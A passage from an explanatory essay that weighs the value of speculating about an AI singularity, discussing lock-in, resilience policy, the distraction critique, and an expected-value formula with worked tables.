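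That is a plausible account of how lock-in could happen, but it doesn't show whether the choices people make now will be the ones locked in. Some treaties have lasted, but in the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928 the great powers renounced war, and eleven years later most of them were fighting the Second World War. MacAskill also admits that many of the last century's major developments were nowhere near foreseeable, even for someone trying hard. A person preparing in 1925 could have built better institutions for handling surprises, but probably couldn't have written a treaty on nuclear weapons.

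### Preparing without a forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to change the world over decades, argue in "AI as Normal Technology" that nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe well enough to base policy on it. So they recommend resilience, meaning measures that help people cope with whatever happens. Governments could require companies to report accidents, protect employees who expose dangers, and strengthen the defences of hospitals and power grids. These measures are useful whether superintelligence comes soon or never.

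They particularly object to confining powerful AI to a few trusted companies. If AI turns out to be a normal technology, this would concentrate power for no benefit, and a single failure or theft could affect everyone.

The COVID pandemic gives their view some support. Britain had a detailed plan, but it was for influenza, and the public inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. South Korea did much better in the first months. It had suffered an outbreak of MERS, a related virus, in 2015, and had then created a fast route for approving new tests. Korea had learned from a smaller outbreak, and accident reporting is meant to make that kind of learning possible.

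But South Korea had a smaller accident first, and a reporting system is no use if the first serious incident leaves one group permanently in charge. Planning for resilience also requires imagining some futures, because a government can't strengthen everything and has to decide which failures to guard against. A power company that has never considered an attack by software agents working together won't design its defences for one.

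The two camps agree more on what to do now than on their forecasts. MacAskill also wants many parties to have access to the best AI, and wants data centres spread across several democratic countries. They disagree most about preparations that make sense only if one expects a fast transition, such as property law for resources beyond the Earth. On Narayanan and Kapoor's view, that work would probably be a waste of time.

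### The charge of distraction

Some critics think speculating about a singularity does harm as well as wasting time. Treder (2009) made this charge early, warning in *Singing the Singularity* that people who expect superintelligence to fix poverty, disease and climate change will see little reason to work on them now. Treder was himself a transhumanist, someone who favours using technology to overcome human limits, and he thought the subject worth discussing if people considered it equally important to relieve present suffering. Readers complained that he was attacking a view hardly anyone held, and that he had based his description of believers on something Yudkowsky wrote as a teenager and no longer agreed with.

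In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the attitudes behind twentieth-century eugenics still shape the effort to build AGI. The acronym covers seven movements that they trace to eugenics, including transhumanism, singularitarianism (the belief that a singularity is coming and that people should work to bring about a good one), effective altruism and longtermism. In their view, companies talk about safety and benefiting humanity to avoid answering for the harm they already do, such as building systems that discriminate against minorities. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test.

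The history of an idea can't show that it is false. If r is above 1, software progress will accelerate on its own, regardless of what the people who first said so believed about heredity. But the history is relevant to values. If most of the people who describe a good future come from similar backgrounds and read the same books, they may, without noticing, leave out things that matter a great deal to everyone else.

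Researchers can test whether the visions distract people from present harms. In three survey experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi studied more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. People were more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe throughout.

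That is fairly good evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed amount of worry, which Nordmann seems to assume. It is weaker evidence about governments, because officials' time and conference agendas are limited. When Britain held a summit in 2023 on the safety of the most advanced AI systems, more than 100 organisations signed a letter protesting that it had shut out the workers and communities most affected by AI. Distraction may therefore be a problem for governments even if it isn't one for the public.

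The two agendas also address some of the same problems. Gebru, Torres and MacAskill all worry that a few companies are gaining too much power. A rule that let outsiders inspect those companies would serve both agendas.

### Putting numbers on it

A simple formula helps to locate the disagreement:

value = p · q · (b − w) · S

Here p is the chance that a transition comes soon, and q is the chance that choices people make now persist through it. The chance that analysis improves those choices is b, and the chance that it makes them worse is w. S stands for the stakes, the difference in value between choosing well and choosing badly. With made-up but not ridiculous numbers,

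0.2 × 0.1 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 0.002

so the analysis is worth 0.2% of the stakes. If the stakes were the lives of everyone on Earth, that would be about 16 million people. This is the value of all the analysis together, and one more essay would contribute a tiny part of it.

| Change to the example | p | q | b − w | Value as a share of the stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.2% |
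| A transition soon is ten times less likely | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.02% |
| Present choices usually persist | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 1% |
| Analysis barely helps | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02% |
| Analysis misleads more often than it helps | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.10 | −0.2% |

Only b − w can make the result negative. The stakes multiply the damage from bad analysis as well as the benefit from good analysis, so if a critic says the scenarios are misleading, replying that the stakes are enormous strengthens the criticism.

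The writers in this dispute mostly disagree about different parts of the formula.

| Writer | What they dispute |
|---|---|
| Nordmann | p is tiny for most imagined technologies, and the formula leaves out what else people could do with their time |
| Roache | A small p doesn't settle the matter if S is large enough |
| Bostrom in 1998 | People know enough about the aftermath for b to exceed w |
| MacAskill | p and q are both larger than most people think |
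| Narayanan and Kapoor | p is small, nobody can estimate it well, and drastic policies based on it make w large |
| Gebru and Torres | w is large because the visions serve their authors and the companies, and S reflects the authors' values |

The formula also leaves out a risk that Narayanan and Kapoor rightly point out. If people act on the analysis and no transition comes, they may do harm for nothing. In the example, the probability of no transition is 0.8. If the unnecessary measures do harm equal to 0.3% of the stakes, the expected loss is 0.24%, which is more than the 0.2% gain. The best candidates for early action are therefore measures that would be sensible even without the forecast. Other measures are worth taking only if p is higher or the harm they might do is small enough.

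The evidence on b and w is thin. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said that early work on misalignment, the danger that an AI system pursues goals its makers didn't intend, had been influential. He had attended the seminars for Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2012 and 2013, years before any system could hold a decent conversation. That early speculation is part of the reason a field of research on misalignment exists today.

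The same speculation may also have brought the danger closer. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that, in his opinion, Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, though Yudkowsky had spent two decades warning about superintelligence. Altman credited him with getting many people interested in the subject and with influencing the decision to start OpenAI. If the early warnings produced both safety researchers and some of the companies they worry about, it is hard to say even with hindsight whether b was larger than w.

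### Other things to do with an imagined society

How likely speculative analysis is to mislead people depends a lot on how they use it, and the risk is greatest when they treat it as prediction. A government that planned its pensions around the details of Hanson's em cities would almost certainly be planning for something that never happens, because a long list of details is unlikely to be entirely right.

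Someone looking for warning signs can use a much less accurate picture. A story in which AI takes over AI research can be wrong about the year, the company and the politics, and still give people a reason to track how much research a company's AI systems do. The main drawback is false alarms, and people can reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand what they would do at each level of AI research.

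Imagined futures can also show where a policy would fail. Rich countries raise roughly half their tax revenue from income tax and social contributions, most of which they take from wages. A treasury could ask what would happen to public finances if wages fell to a tenth of their present level, as in Hanson's model, or if they doubled. Even without believing either scenario, it could see that hospital funding depends on people having jobs. It might then plan how it could tax something else, since making such a plan costs little and doesn't commit anyone to using it.

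Nordmann himself endorses using imagined cases to clarify values. Philosophers have always invented impossible cases, and he doesn't object as long as they don't come to believe them. He thinks it is revealing to ask people whether they would choose roughly the body and mind they have if they could choose any.

*The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics* (Johnson and Romanis, 2023) collects examples of this from medicine and technology. Several writers have imagined what would happen if artificial wombs arrived in today's hospitals. One describes a world in which white women choose whether to use the machines, while doctors pressure black women to use them. The technology doesn't exist in that form, but the story draws attention to the unequal treatment that pregnant women already receive.

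Tess Johnson and Elizabeth Chloe Romanis also mention an online project that asked people whom a driverless car should save in an unavoidable crash. Such debates influenced the law in at least one country. Germany's 2021 law on driverless cars forbids them to weigh lives by personal characteristics such as age, though many of the project's respondents would have spared the young before the old. Legislators were able to set this rule before any manufacturer had built cars that weighed lives this way.

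Johnson and Romanis defend speculation on the condition that writers say plainly that they are speculating, explain what is and isn't possible now, and are open about their own values. They add that writers should ask whether anyone ought to build the technology, because starting from the problems it will cause makes its arrival seem settled. Racine, Martin Rubio and colleagues (2014), in *The value and pitfalls of speculation about science and technology in bioethics*, raised similar worries about the debate over drugs that healthy people take to think better. Ethicists had argued at length over whether such drugs were fair, but later reviews of the trials found that the benefits for healthy people were small.

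Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) is the most thorough attempt to use a post-singularity society in this way. Bostrom assumes, rather than argues, that things will go well, and asks what people would do with themselves if machines could do everything better. Losing paid work is the easier problem, since people could fill their days with sport, gardening and children. But many of the things people do outside work would also lose their point if a pill kept you as fit as running does, a machine designed a garden you liked better than your own, and another looked after your children more wisely than you could.

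People in that society could still enjoy pleasure and beauty, do things for their own sake, and set themselves goals, as soccer players do when they agree not to pick up the ball. They could also have obligations that only a person can meet. If a friend wants you at her wedding, for example, even a better guest can't take your place. Thinking about these possibilities helps people work out how much of what they value about work is the money, the usefulness or the company, though it can't be used to predict when a singularity will come.

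Real cases are a poor guide here because they combine too many possible causes. When the mill in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed in 1930, nearly everyone lost their jobs. Researchers who went to live there found that people borrowed about half as many library books as before, even though they had more time to read and the library had stopped charging. Lack of work alone may not explain this loss of interest, because the villagers were also poor and frightened, and no one could remove the poverty to see what idleness would have done by itself. Bostrom can remove it in a thought experiment, but he then has to guess how people would behave.
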